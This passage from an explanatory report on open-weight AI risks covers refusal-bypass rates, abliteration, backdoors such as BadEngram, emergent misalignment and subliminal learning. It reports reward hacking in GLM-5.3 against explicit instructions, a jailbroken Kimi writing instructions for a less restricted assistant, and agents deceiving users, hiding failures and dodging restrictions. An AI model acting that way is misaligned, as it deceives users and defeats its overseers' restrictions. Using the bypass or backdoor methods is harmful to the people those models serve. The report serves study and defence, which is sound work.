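| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 10 exploit-development tasks | None |
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks | None |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | 13 simulated attacks | None |
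| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Standard sets of harmful requests | About as many as Anthropic's own models |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3, abliterated | The same sets | 2% to 12% |

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 apparently refuse requests with an obviously harmful purpose but comply when the task looks like ordinary security research. CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. Abliteration therefore adds little for tasks that look like security research, because the released models already do them. It probably adds more for openly malicious requests. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions far more often than the US models but less often than other Chinese models, so removing its remaining refusals would make some difference. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts, not modified copies.

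These refusals also hinder legitimate users. Someone defending a network may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and a model that refuses every such task would not help them much.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Anthropic tested whether simple techniques could bypass GLM-5.3's refusals. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models.

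The figures in that range come from different conditions. @IT explains that two ways of prompting the model produced 64% and 92%, while a modified copy produced the 100%. It cautions that this does not mean GLM-5.3's safeguards fail every time. The comparison with Claude is most informative for the first two figures, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights and so no outsider could attempt the third. That difference is itself important to someone choosing a model for an attack.

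GLM-5.3 was also nearly as good at building exploits as Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted access to because of that ability. In one set of 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits and Mythos 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in four and Mythos in six. These differences are too small to show which is better. The earlier open-weight models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored zero on the harder set, so GLM-5.3 had an ability they lacked. In another trial, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built a multi-step attack from known flaws. This took 20 minutes of human work and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

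Fasano and colleagues conclude that the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities. The defenders with early access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and their head start lasted about five months. How much that head start protected users depends on how many of the flaws had been fixed by the time it ended, and how many users had installed the fixes.

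Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It sells closed models, competes with Z.AI and is considering a stock market listing, as Tom's Hardware notes. CAISI independently described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind the leading US systems, so the claim about its abilities has support beyond Anthropic. The bypass rates come only from Anthropic, and it would be useful for a group with nothing to sell to repeat the measurements. Mindgard and Alice also benefit when customers worry about unsafe models. CAISI has no commercial interest, but it is part of a government that regards Chinese AI as a rival.

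Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks to finish security tests and strengthen the safeguards, and planned to offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. An analyst at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told them this was, to his knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release. But a company can verify users only on its own service. Irregular used the publicly released weights and encountered no refusals.

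### Misaligned behaviour in the same models

Irregular also found a fault in GLM-5.3 that was unrelated to refusals. In one set of tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the researchers told it not to, and used that code to reach correct answers. They called this reward hacking, which means breaking the rules of a task to get a good score. An operator could have this problem even with every safeguard in place. According to Help Net Security, the researchers advised companies to test how reliably such models follow restrictions before giving them more autonomy.

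Mindgard found a different problem in Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.6. After Mindgard's researchers jailbroke the model, it still held back on some requests, such as planning a bombing. It then wrote instructions for a second assistant with fewer limits, which gave more detailed answers. One of the researchers told CBS News that a jailbroken agent could in theory create a swarm of others. The experiment produced only one assistant, over a week of work by researchers trying to make the model misbehave, but the same could happen on a private computer without Moonshot knowing.

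Abliteration might also make an agent easier for outsiders to take over. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document for an agent to read and follow. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2 and none worked, but it did not try them on an abliterated copy. An agent trained or edited never to refuse might well follow more of these hidden instructions, but this is an untested guess.

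### Recorded misuse of open models

The firmest finding, reported by Bengio and colleagues, is that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. Casper and colleagues say the same, citing among others the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and works to get them removed. Neither paper gives a number of images, victims or offenders, so the ranking doesn't show how much of this imagery is being made. Investigators can examine only images that are posted, reported or found on seized devices, and they then have to work out which model produced them.

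The evidence on sexual deepfakes of adults is thinner, although in 2024 Kapoor and colleagues already considered the added risk from open image models substantial. Several accounts on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography, according to WXXI News. These claims don't establish whether the pornography depicted real people or how much of it there was.

On criminal chatbots, Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but they give no figure for users or victims. Alice's researchers found a user on a cybercrime forum who wanted to get round a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another who recommended a tool for removing them. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a New York building.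 These are only online posts, and the people who wrote them may have been boasting or lying. WXXI News does not report that either exchange led to a crime.

None of these accounts traces a completed attack to an open-weight model, but such attacks would be hard to trace even if they were common. Malware and scam emails don't usually show which model wrote them. Police can ask the provider of a closed model for its records, but if the attacker ran a model on a private computer, police would probably have to seize the computer.

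### Closed models and the bias in the record

People also misuse closed models. WXXI News notes that they have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and generate deepfake child abuse imagery, despite the guardrails. Some of these cases come to light because the provider can review its users' activity, as when Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that might support biological weapons. A provider's count leaves out users who disguised their purpose well enough to avoid detection, and the public learns only of the cases the provider chooses to disclose. A company that investigates its users thoroughly and publishes what it finds can therefore look worse than one that does neither.

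Investigators are far more likely to find misuse on a hosted service than on a private machine. Suppose people misuse closed models and open models 1,000 times each in a year. If 20% of the closed cases become public but only 1% of the open ones, the public record will contain 200 closed cases and 10 open ones. Someone who took that record at face value would conclude that about 95% of misuse involved closed models, when the true share was half.

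More generally, if $M$ is the true number of cases and $d$ the share that becomes public, then

$$\frac{\text{recorded closed cases}}{\text{recorded open cases}} = \frac{M_{\text{closed}}}{M_{\text{open}}} \times \frac{d_{\text{closed}}}{d_{\text{open}}}$$

If a record had 20 cases of misuse involving closed models for every case involving open ones, the true rates would depend on how much more likely the closed-model cases were to become public. If they were 20 times as likely, misuse of the two kinds of model would be equally common. If they were only five times as likely, misuse of closed models would be four times as common, and if they were 100 times as likely, misuse of open models would be five times as common. Nobody has a good estimate of how much more likely closed-model cases are to become public, so the record isn't enough to determine which kind of model people misuse more.

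Investigators of abuse imagery can start from the images instead of a provider's logs, so their findings offer a partial check on whether those logs skew the record of misuse. They find that open models are used most, whereas closed models account for most of the documented criminal use that RUSI describes. Skewed logs could explain this difference, but so could users' preferences. Offenders may prefer open models for images that closed services refuse to make, while fraudsters prefer closed chatbots because they are better or more convenient.

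The same bias affects what is known about misaligned behaviour. Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived users, concealed failures or tried to get round restrictions, according to The Straits Times. Reuters found no evidence that any had independently escaped their operators' control, as agents at US companies had. The difference may be real, since the US models are more capable. But OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models themselves and can search their records after an incident, while a company that runs GLM-5.3 on its own servers may keep no such records and never tell Z.AI about the problem.

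## Flaws inherited and created in derived models

A company that builds a product on GLM-5.3 starts with the model's faults. For instance, the product may share the reward hacking that Irregular found, unless the company's fine-tuning happens to correct it. Closed models can have the same fault, as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did.

These cases don't show whether open or closed models misbehave more often as released, because the testers used different tasks and the closed models were more capable, which gave them more ways to cause trouble. Papadopoulos and colleagues did test both kinds in the same experiment, and the belief they planted took hold in both open models but only one of the four closed ones. That result is mildly unfavourable to open models, but six models is a very small sample, and differences in safety training would explain the result at least as well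 as openness. Publishing the weights does, however, let other people build on the model, including its faults.

### Families of models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied the 1.86 million models then listed on Hugging Face. Uploaders can tag a derived model with the name of the model it came from, and the study joined these tags into family trees. One modest family descends from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, five fine-tuned and the rest compressed. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own.

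Most families are broad and shallow like this one, though a few chains run to nearly 40 generations. The researchers counted about 191,000 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child. About 41,000 of those children (21%) also have a recorded grandparent, including about 11,000 (6%) with a great-grandparent. The rest are only one step from the top of their recorded tree.

The true families are larger. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tag is optional and that Hugging Face cannot verify it. People leave it out, fill it in wrongly, or re-upload someone else's model without it. Laufer and colleagues also treat different sizes of one release as unrelated, although the developer may well have trained them on much the same data.

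The changes between parent and derived models recorded in this study are mostly in their licences and documentation. The licence changed in 15% of cases and the stated task in 23%. Derived models tend to list fewer languages than their parents, usually keeping English, and their makers often attach a more permissive licence, sometimes against the parent's terms. A parent's description page is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models have a page written at least partly by software. These findings don't show whether a derived model refuses the same requests as its parent or has the same backdoor, but they suggest that a warning on the original model's page could easily be missing a generation or two later.

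Laufer and colleagues also found that sibling models resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, because different makers tend to change the same things. The study didn't test behaviour, but if behaviour follows the same pattern, many people fine-tuning one model for similar purposes might independently weaken the same safeguard.

Alibaba's Qwen was the base for 69% of new derived language models in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. The report tracked about 1,500 major open models and their fine-tunes, leaving out fine-tunes with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run locally.

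Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, according to Fortune (2026). An earlier Hugging Face post, *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, suggests one reason for the difference. By mid-2025, about 113,000 models used Qwen as their base, while more than 200,000 mentioned Qwen in their tags. Alibaba has released over 460 Qwen models, so even on Hugging Face's August 2026 count, the average one has about 330 derived models. A fault in a popular Qwen model could reach thousands of derived models, but it wouldn't reach every model derived from Qwen.

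### What a child model keeps

By default, a child model keeps whatever its own fine-tuning doesn't disturb. Ogawa and colleagues traced this inheritance in 25 small family trees, which they built by fine-tuning models on one task after another. They measured the probability each model assigned to the training examples for each task. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to that task's examples, and the model's children tend to keep this increase after further training on something else. Using only these probabilities, the researchers identified a model's true parent 74% of the time, compared with 13% to 17% for random guesses.

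Weaknesses can persist in the same way. Ogawa and colleagues cite work on adversarial prompts, which are inputs crafted to make a model misbehave. In that work, prompts developed against an original model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models did. An attacker can therefore develop prompts on a public base model and try them on products built from it, even if the companies selling those products keep their own weights private.

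Refusals are less durable. A model's "refusal direction" is roughly the pattern of internal activity that separates its response to harmful requests from its response to harmless ones. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared this direction in original and derived models, on a scale where 1 means unchanged and 0 means unrelated. The values ran from 0.18 to 1.00 in the family of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, and from 0.71 to 0.98 in the family of Qwen3-1.7B. (The lowest Llama value may belong to a version included in the comparison that predates Meta's safety training.) Models derived from the same parent can therefore differ a great deal in how much of its refusal mechanism they keep. However, the measure poorly predicted how well the models then scored, so it can't replace testing them.

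Merging has a different effect depending on where the flaw came from. Suppose two models were fine-tuned from a base with weights $W$, one changing the weights by $a$ and the other by $b$. Averaging them gives

$$\frac{(W + a) + (W + b)}{2} = W + \frac{a + b}{2}$$

A flaw that only one of the two models picked up is part of $a$, so merging halves it in the weights. The flaw may or may not fade, since behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights. A flaw in the base model is part of $W$, so the merged model inherits it in full. Merging also halves safety training that was added to only one of the two models, which would help explain the warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that merging can weaken protections.

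Compressing a model preserves large patterns in its weights but may remove very small adjustments, whether they came from a late round of safety training or from tampering. It is hard to predict which adjustments a given compression will remove. Help Net Security reports the two companies' warning about compression but gives no figures.

### Backdoors in derived models

A backdoor probably survives fine-tuning better than a refusal does. Ordinary fine-tuning data almost never contains the trigger, so the training does little to remove the hidden behaviour. If a company fine-tuned a model like the Qwen one that ProjectDiscovery backdoored, for example to handle customer service, it could easily pass the backdoor on to its customers.

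A second demonstration, called BadEngram, came from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe. Some newer models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, have a built-in memory for recalling what they learned in training. According to Help Net Security, the researchers planted a lasting backdoor by changing this memory, altering about 0.02% of the model's parameters in one controlled experiment.

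Someone with the original file could detect even a change that small if the suspect file was supposed to be an exact copy. But a fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from its parent, often in most of its weights, so a tiny malicious change is hard to tell from the legitimate ones. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to use cryptographic signatures, which confirm that a file is the one its publisher released. But a signature on Alibaba's original doesn't verify a stranger's fine-tune of it, and the stranger's own signature would only prove who made the fine-tune. Ogawa and colleagues cite a method for detecting backdoors that works less well without the base model's weights, so a missing or false parentage tag makes a backdoor harder to find.

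Researchers created both backdoors. The backdoors show that someone could pass a backdoor from a model to others derived from it, but not how many such backdoors are already in circulation.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

People can also create a serious flaw by accident. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow, flawed task misbehaves in areas the training did not cover.

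In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that GPT-4o gave misaligned replies to a broad range of test questions after being trained on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. In an example from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the user wants a script that accepts only the company's own web addresses. The assistant supplies a check so loose that an attacker's address could get through, and it doesn't mention the hole.

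A popular explanation is based on the personas, or kinds of people, that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. An assistant that hands over dangerous code without warning the user resembles a careless or malicious person more than a helpful one. Training on the code may strengthen that whole persona, which then affects the model's answers to other questions.

Training on incorrect advice can have the same effect as training on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports this for eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and each of these datasets produced more misalignment than the code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and subtle errors are the ones a company is most likely to miss in its own data. However, these datasets were full of wrong answers, whereas a careless company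 would more likely have a few among many good ones.

The effect is much less reliable in open models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a replication that trained each model on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, to separate the effect of the security holes from the effect of fine-tuning on code at all. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o got worse on all six tests. Misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, by 19.5 on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and by 13.4 on a general alignment test.

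They then trained 12 open-weight models, with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, twice each from different random starting points. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became significantly more misaligned both times. Three others did so once, and some of those results could be flukes. If the researchers used the usual 5% significance threshold and no model was really affected, on average about one of the 12 would show the effect in exactly one run by chance. The chance of at least one model showing it in both runs would be only about 3%, so the two consistent results are probably real.

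Another control tests the role of intent by training the model on the same insecure code, but with the user saying it is for teaching. If the misalignment disappears, the model must have been responding to the apparent bad faith and not to the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that in one 2025 study of open-weight models, those trained on the teaching version were still significantly more misaligned than the originals. Apparent bad faith may therefore be only part of the cause in open models.

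In the 12-model replication, the models that were best aligned at the start tended to worsen more. This could mean that careful alignment is fragile, or simply that a model that already scores badly has less room to fall.

The replications are fairly reassuring about small open models but less so about the largest ones. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters are the most used, accounting for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. The replications also mostly concern insecure code, which had a weaker effect than bad advice in GPT-4o.

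A maker who notices the problem may find it hard to remove completely. In the replication, stopping training early removed the problem in one model but only suppressed it in another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also cites a study of three mitigations that developers use in production. The mitigations reduced the misbehaviour, but some of what remained appeared only in response to particular triggers, a few of which were harmless prompts. Someone who tested the repaired model with the original questions might conclude that the flaw was gone.

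### Safeguards lost by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data isn't flawed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews experiments from 2024 in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average. Training on primary-school maths problems also weakened the Llama model's safeguards. Because GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, these results show that the risk isn't limited to open-weight models.

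According to *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), a common explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of what the weights store, and that broad training for a new task overwrites it. The paper adds that other researchers dispute this because they found that safety and ability can't be separated so cleanly.

Laboratory fine-tunes may not resemble the ones people publish. Han and Takahashi compared 12 published fine-tunes from Hugging Face with the safety-trained originals. The safety score measures how often a model avoids complying with harmful requests, and a second score measures how often it accepts harmless ones. Both run from 0 to 100. The table shows the change from the original for seven of the 12 models.

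| Derived model | Original | Change in safety | Change in accepting harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama-3.2-1B | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| code-instruct | Llama-3.2-1B | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Abliterated | Llama-3.2-1B | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen3-1.7B | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Qwen3-1.7B | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen3-1.7B | +18.5 | −29.7 |

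The eight Llama models lost 4.9 points of safety on average. One of them was the version from before Meta's safety training, which scored far lower than the others. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. The four Qwen models gained 0.7 points. But Qwen3-1.7B-FC, which gained the most, also refused many more harmless requests, so it hadn't become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

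Oddly, the abliterated model lost only 1.9 points, even though it was deliberately edited to remove refusals. The edit may have been done poorly, or the original model may already have complied with so many harmful requests that there was little refusal left to remove. Either way, such a small drop makes a loss of three points on this scale hard to interpret. Seth and colleagues similarly warn that a high average refusal rate can come from a model that refuses the right things or from one that refuses indiscriminately.

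Medical models are not clearly safer or less safe than their general-purpose counterparts. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with those counterparts. The medical models committed safety violations slightly less often, by 3.4 percentage points on average, but only seven of the 14 did better and the difference could easily be due to chance. The UltraMedical models did better, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models did worse. Google's MedGemma did worse in its 4-billion-parameter version and better in its 27-billion-parameter version. The specific data each maker trained on probably matters more than the subject.

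### How common these flaws are

The results on accidental loss come from about 25 real derived models, although more than 150,000 have been made from Qwen alone. Han and Takahashi looked for well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, such as a model trained on harmful data, rather than choosing at random. Their averages therefore can't be applied to Hugging Face as a whole.

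The evidence on emergent misalignment is even less useful for judging how common it is in practice. The experimenters deliberately wrote or chose flawed data, so their results show how a model reacts to such data but not how many makers use it. Checking the data directly is getting harder. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

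A random sample would help a great deal and needn't be large. If researchers tested 300 randomly chosen derived models for broad misalignment and found it in none of them, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. There could still be up to about 1,500 affected models in the Qwen family. Most derived models have very few users, though, so sampling in proportion to downloads would be at least as useful.

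### Repairing a family of models

If a developer finds a flaw in an open base model and publishes a corrected version, the correction reaches derived models only if their makers notice it, download it and repeat their own fine-tuning on it. Makers who built on those derived models have to wait for the updated versions and then do the same. Tse and colleagues stress that each of these steps is voluntary.

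In a hypothetical example, developers build four models from a base model, four from each of those, and four from each model in that second generation. Half of the developers who are offered a corrected version of the model they built on use it.

| Generation | Models | Offered a corrected parent | Corrected | Still flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Grandchildren | 16 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
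| Great-grandchildren | 64 | 16 | 8 | 56 |
| Total | 84 | 28 | 14 | 70 |

If a share $s$ of developers adopts the fix at each step, the share of models corrected in generation $g$ is $s^g$. At 90% adoption, 73% of third-generation models are corrected. At 50% adoption, that falls to 12.5%, and only a sixth of the whole model family is corrected.

If the 84 models were instead products calling one closed model, the provider could correct all of them on the same day, but it could also break them all with one bad update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Someone who holds a copy of an open model can at least decline such an update.

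The invented tree exaggerates the problem because three-quarters of its members are great-grandchildren, whereas real families are much shallower. With the generation sizes implied by Laufer and colleagues and the same 50% adoption, about 44% of recorded fine-tunes would be corrected, close to the 50% expected if every maker worked directly from the base. In real families, the length of the chain therefore matters less than whether the makers at the first step update their models.

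Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress and repackage popular models. One of them, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. If an intermediary like this promptly replaces its files when a flaw is fixed, many users get the corrected model the next time they download it. If it doesn't, they may keep installing the flawed one without knowing that a fix exists.

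The developer of a base model has no list of who built on it, so a warning about a flaw may never reach the makers of derived models. The parentage tags are the closest substitute, but they are incomplete and omit private derived models. Even if the warning arrives, a maker who did the fine-tuning a year ago may have lost the data or moved to another job.

Han and Takahashi offer a way to skip some of these steps. They extract the refusal direction once from the safety-trained original, which takes a minute or two on one older graphics processor, and turn it into a small file that anyone can add to any model in the same family without retraining. On the eight Llama models, adding the file raised the safety score by about 8.5 points on average, more than those models had lost. The maker of a third-generation model could use it without waiting for the maker of the second. On the Qwen models,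 the safety gains came with a larger rise in refusals of harmless requests or a larger drop in general ability, depending on how the researchers built the file. They didn't test the method against attackers who adapt to it, and they warn that publishing such files is risky because the same direction can help someone remove refusals. The method also repairs only weakened refusals, so a backdoor would have to be found and repaired separately.

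## Traits passed on through training data written by models

A model can pick up a flaw from another model by training on text that the other model wrote, even if its developer never uses the other model's weights. A careful reader of the data can often find the cause, as when a student model trains on insecure code written by a teacher model. In subliminal learning, however, the student acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, even after someone has filtered out every visible trace of the trait.

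### The owl experiment

Alex Cloud and colleagues announced the effect in July 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. In the owl experiment, the teacher's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) included an instruction to love owls. The student trained on the teacher's lists of numbers without that instruction. In an example from Willison's *Subliminal Learning* (2025), the teacher extends the list 693, 738, 556 with 347 and 982. A filter removed any answer containing anything other than correctly formatted numbers. Asked for its favourite animal, GPT-4.1 answered "Dolphin" before training on the remaining lists and "Owl" afterwards. The effect also appears when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.

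Training on lists of numbers might change a model's favourite animal for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference, so experimenters also train a control student on lists from a teacher with no special instruction. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) did this with cats and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Across 2,000 answers each, the original model chose cats 3.1% of the time, the control student 2.9%, and the student of a teacher instructed to love cats 91.1%. Students chose cats 63.1% of the time when that teacher had responded to random gibberish instead of numbers, and 34.3% when it had answered medical questions. The medical result is the most relevant to companies, which are more likely to train on answers to questions than on random numbers.

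The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, also tried cats with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and their students chose cats 6.5% of the time, up from 1.7%. Owls rose from 1.1% to 30.7%, with large differences between runs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that repeating the data generation with a different random seed changed the result much more than repeating the training did. Some batches of numbers therefore seem to carry a trait much better than others, which may partly explain the variation.

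### Misalignment in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues also trained student models on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher model. They removed numbers with negative associations, but the students still produced harmful outputs, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない* (2026).

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with a teacher whose system prompt made it malicious. After training on lists of numbers from this teacher, a Qwen student gave misaligned replies 29.5% of the time, up from zero. A student based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did so 0.6% of the time. In a second test, they generated 40,000 lists per model and trained on the 10,000 that carried the strongest signal. The rate was 45.2% for Qwen, 8.2% for Google's Gemma-3-12B and 0.8% for Llama.

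A student model that misbehaves in 30% of its replies would fail almost any safety test, so its developer would probably notice. A fault that was rarer or appeared only under particular conditions could go undetected.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument, which has four steps:

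1. The teacher and the student start with identical weights.
2. Training gives the teacher its trait and shifts its weights by a small amount, $\Delta$.
3. This shift also changes the teacher's outputs on unrelated prompts, by about $J\Delta$. Here $J$ is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight.
4. The student takes one small training step to bring its own outputs closer to the teacher's. If the step size is $\eta$, its weights shift by $\delta = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta$.

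Multiplying the two shifts together shows whether the student moved in the teacher's direction:

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. It moves the student closer unless the teacher's outputs on those prompts haven't changed at all.

A student can move closer to its teacher without acquiring the teacher's trait. In a simple example, the student and teacher each have two weights that start at 0, and training has moved both of the teacher's weights to 1. A model's output on number prompts is the first weight plus twice the second, so the teacher outputs 3 and the student 0. One training step might move the student's weights to 0.3 and 0.6, which is closer to the teacher's. But if fondness for owls equals twice the first weight minus the second, the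 teacher scores 1 and the student still scores 0. This can't happen if the teacher acquired its fondness in a single small step, because its weights then moved in the direction that increases the fondness fastest, but real teachers usually train for many steps.

The theorem assumes identical starting weights, a small change in the teacher and a single small training step for the student. It doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, because that teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions. But Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with teachers that acquired their preference through fine-tuning.

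*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the argument holds over many training steps, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same weights and trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it identified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. On average, only a tiny part of each training step also improved digit recognition. When the researchers removed that part from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the spare outputs just as well.

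Liu and colleagues found a similar build-up in language models. An example's measured bias barely predicted the effect of training on it once, but the average bias of a batch predicted the effect of 200 training steps quite well. If the trait is spread across many examples like this, deleting a few suspicious ones probably won't help much.

The digit networks also show where the theorem stops being useful. Zhang and Chen found that transfer weakened when training had moved the teacher very far from the starting point, or when the outputs that the student copied revealed little of what the teacher had learned. In one test, they trained teachers to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals, and the students copied only the teachers' answers about digits. A small, simple network picked up 41% of the teacher's confusion, while convolutional networks, which are designed for images, picked up almost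 none.

### What carries the trait

The theorem doesn't explain what in the numbers carries a fondness for owls. Blank and colleagues think the answer involves steering vectors, which are fixed sets of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. In Qwen and Gemma models, they found that the instruction to love an animal works much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the data.

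Their best evidence comes from intervening on each model. When they left the instruction in place but removed the vector from the teacher, students trained on its numbers picked up almost none of the trait. When they added the vector without the instruction, students did pick up the trait. Reversing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the behaviour. The vectors also helped predict which animal preferences would transfer. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's preferences, and students didn't learn those preferences.

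*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) supports this account, though less strongly. It compares the change in 30 students with the change caused by the teacher's instruction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.63, and the students moved only about a quarter of the way along the teacher's direction.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a larger role to accidental connections inside the model. For example, a network's weights might link owls with the number 347 for no reason a person could guess. To test this, the experimenters added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer became stronger, as expected if accidental connections carry the trait.

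These two accounts are compatible. The student could learn the steering vector, while accidental connections determine which numbers carry information about it. This would also explain why transfer between different models is weak, since each model would have its own accidental connections.

Researchers also disagree about whether the order of the numbers matters. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers across a teacher's answers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made artificial lists that copied only how often the teacher began an answer with each number, and these kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia, a family of small open models. Similar lists kept only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another open family. Counting numbers might therefore reveal a trait in the data from some models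 but could easily miss one in the data from others.

### Dependence on the training method

Many of these experiments used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on instead. A setting called the rank controls how much the add-on can change. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that transfer in Qwen and Gemma models was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the experimenters trained all the weights. In one Qwen test, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512.

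Blank and colleagues likewise found that animal preferences were passed on only under low-rank training. The transfer also required an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. It failed with plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights.

Tang and colleagues contradict both claims. They found transfer in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters after training all its weights with plain gradient descent, though this took a much higher learning rate. The digit networks didn't use LoRA either. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't seem to be only a product of LoRA. But Pythia-160M is more than 40 times smaller than the Qwen model in the other experiments, so the effect may still be much weaker when developers fully fine-tune models of the size companies use.

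The effect can also depend on the system prompt. In one experiment, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* trained a Qwen student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. The paper reasonably treats this as evidence that subliminal learning is fragile. The result also means that a developer who tests a student with one system prompt could miss a trait that appears when a customer uses another.

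### Transfer between different models

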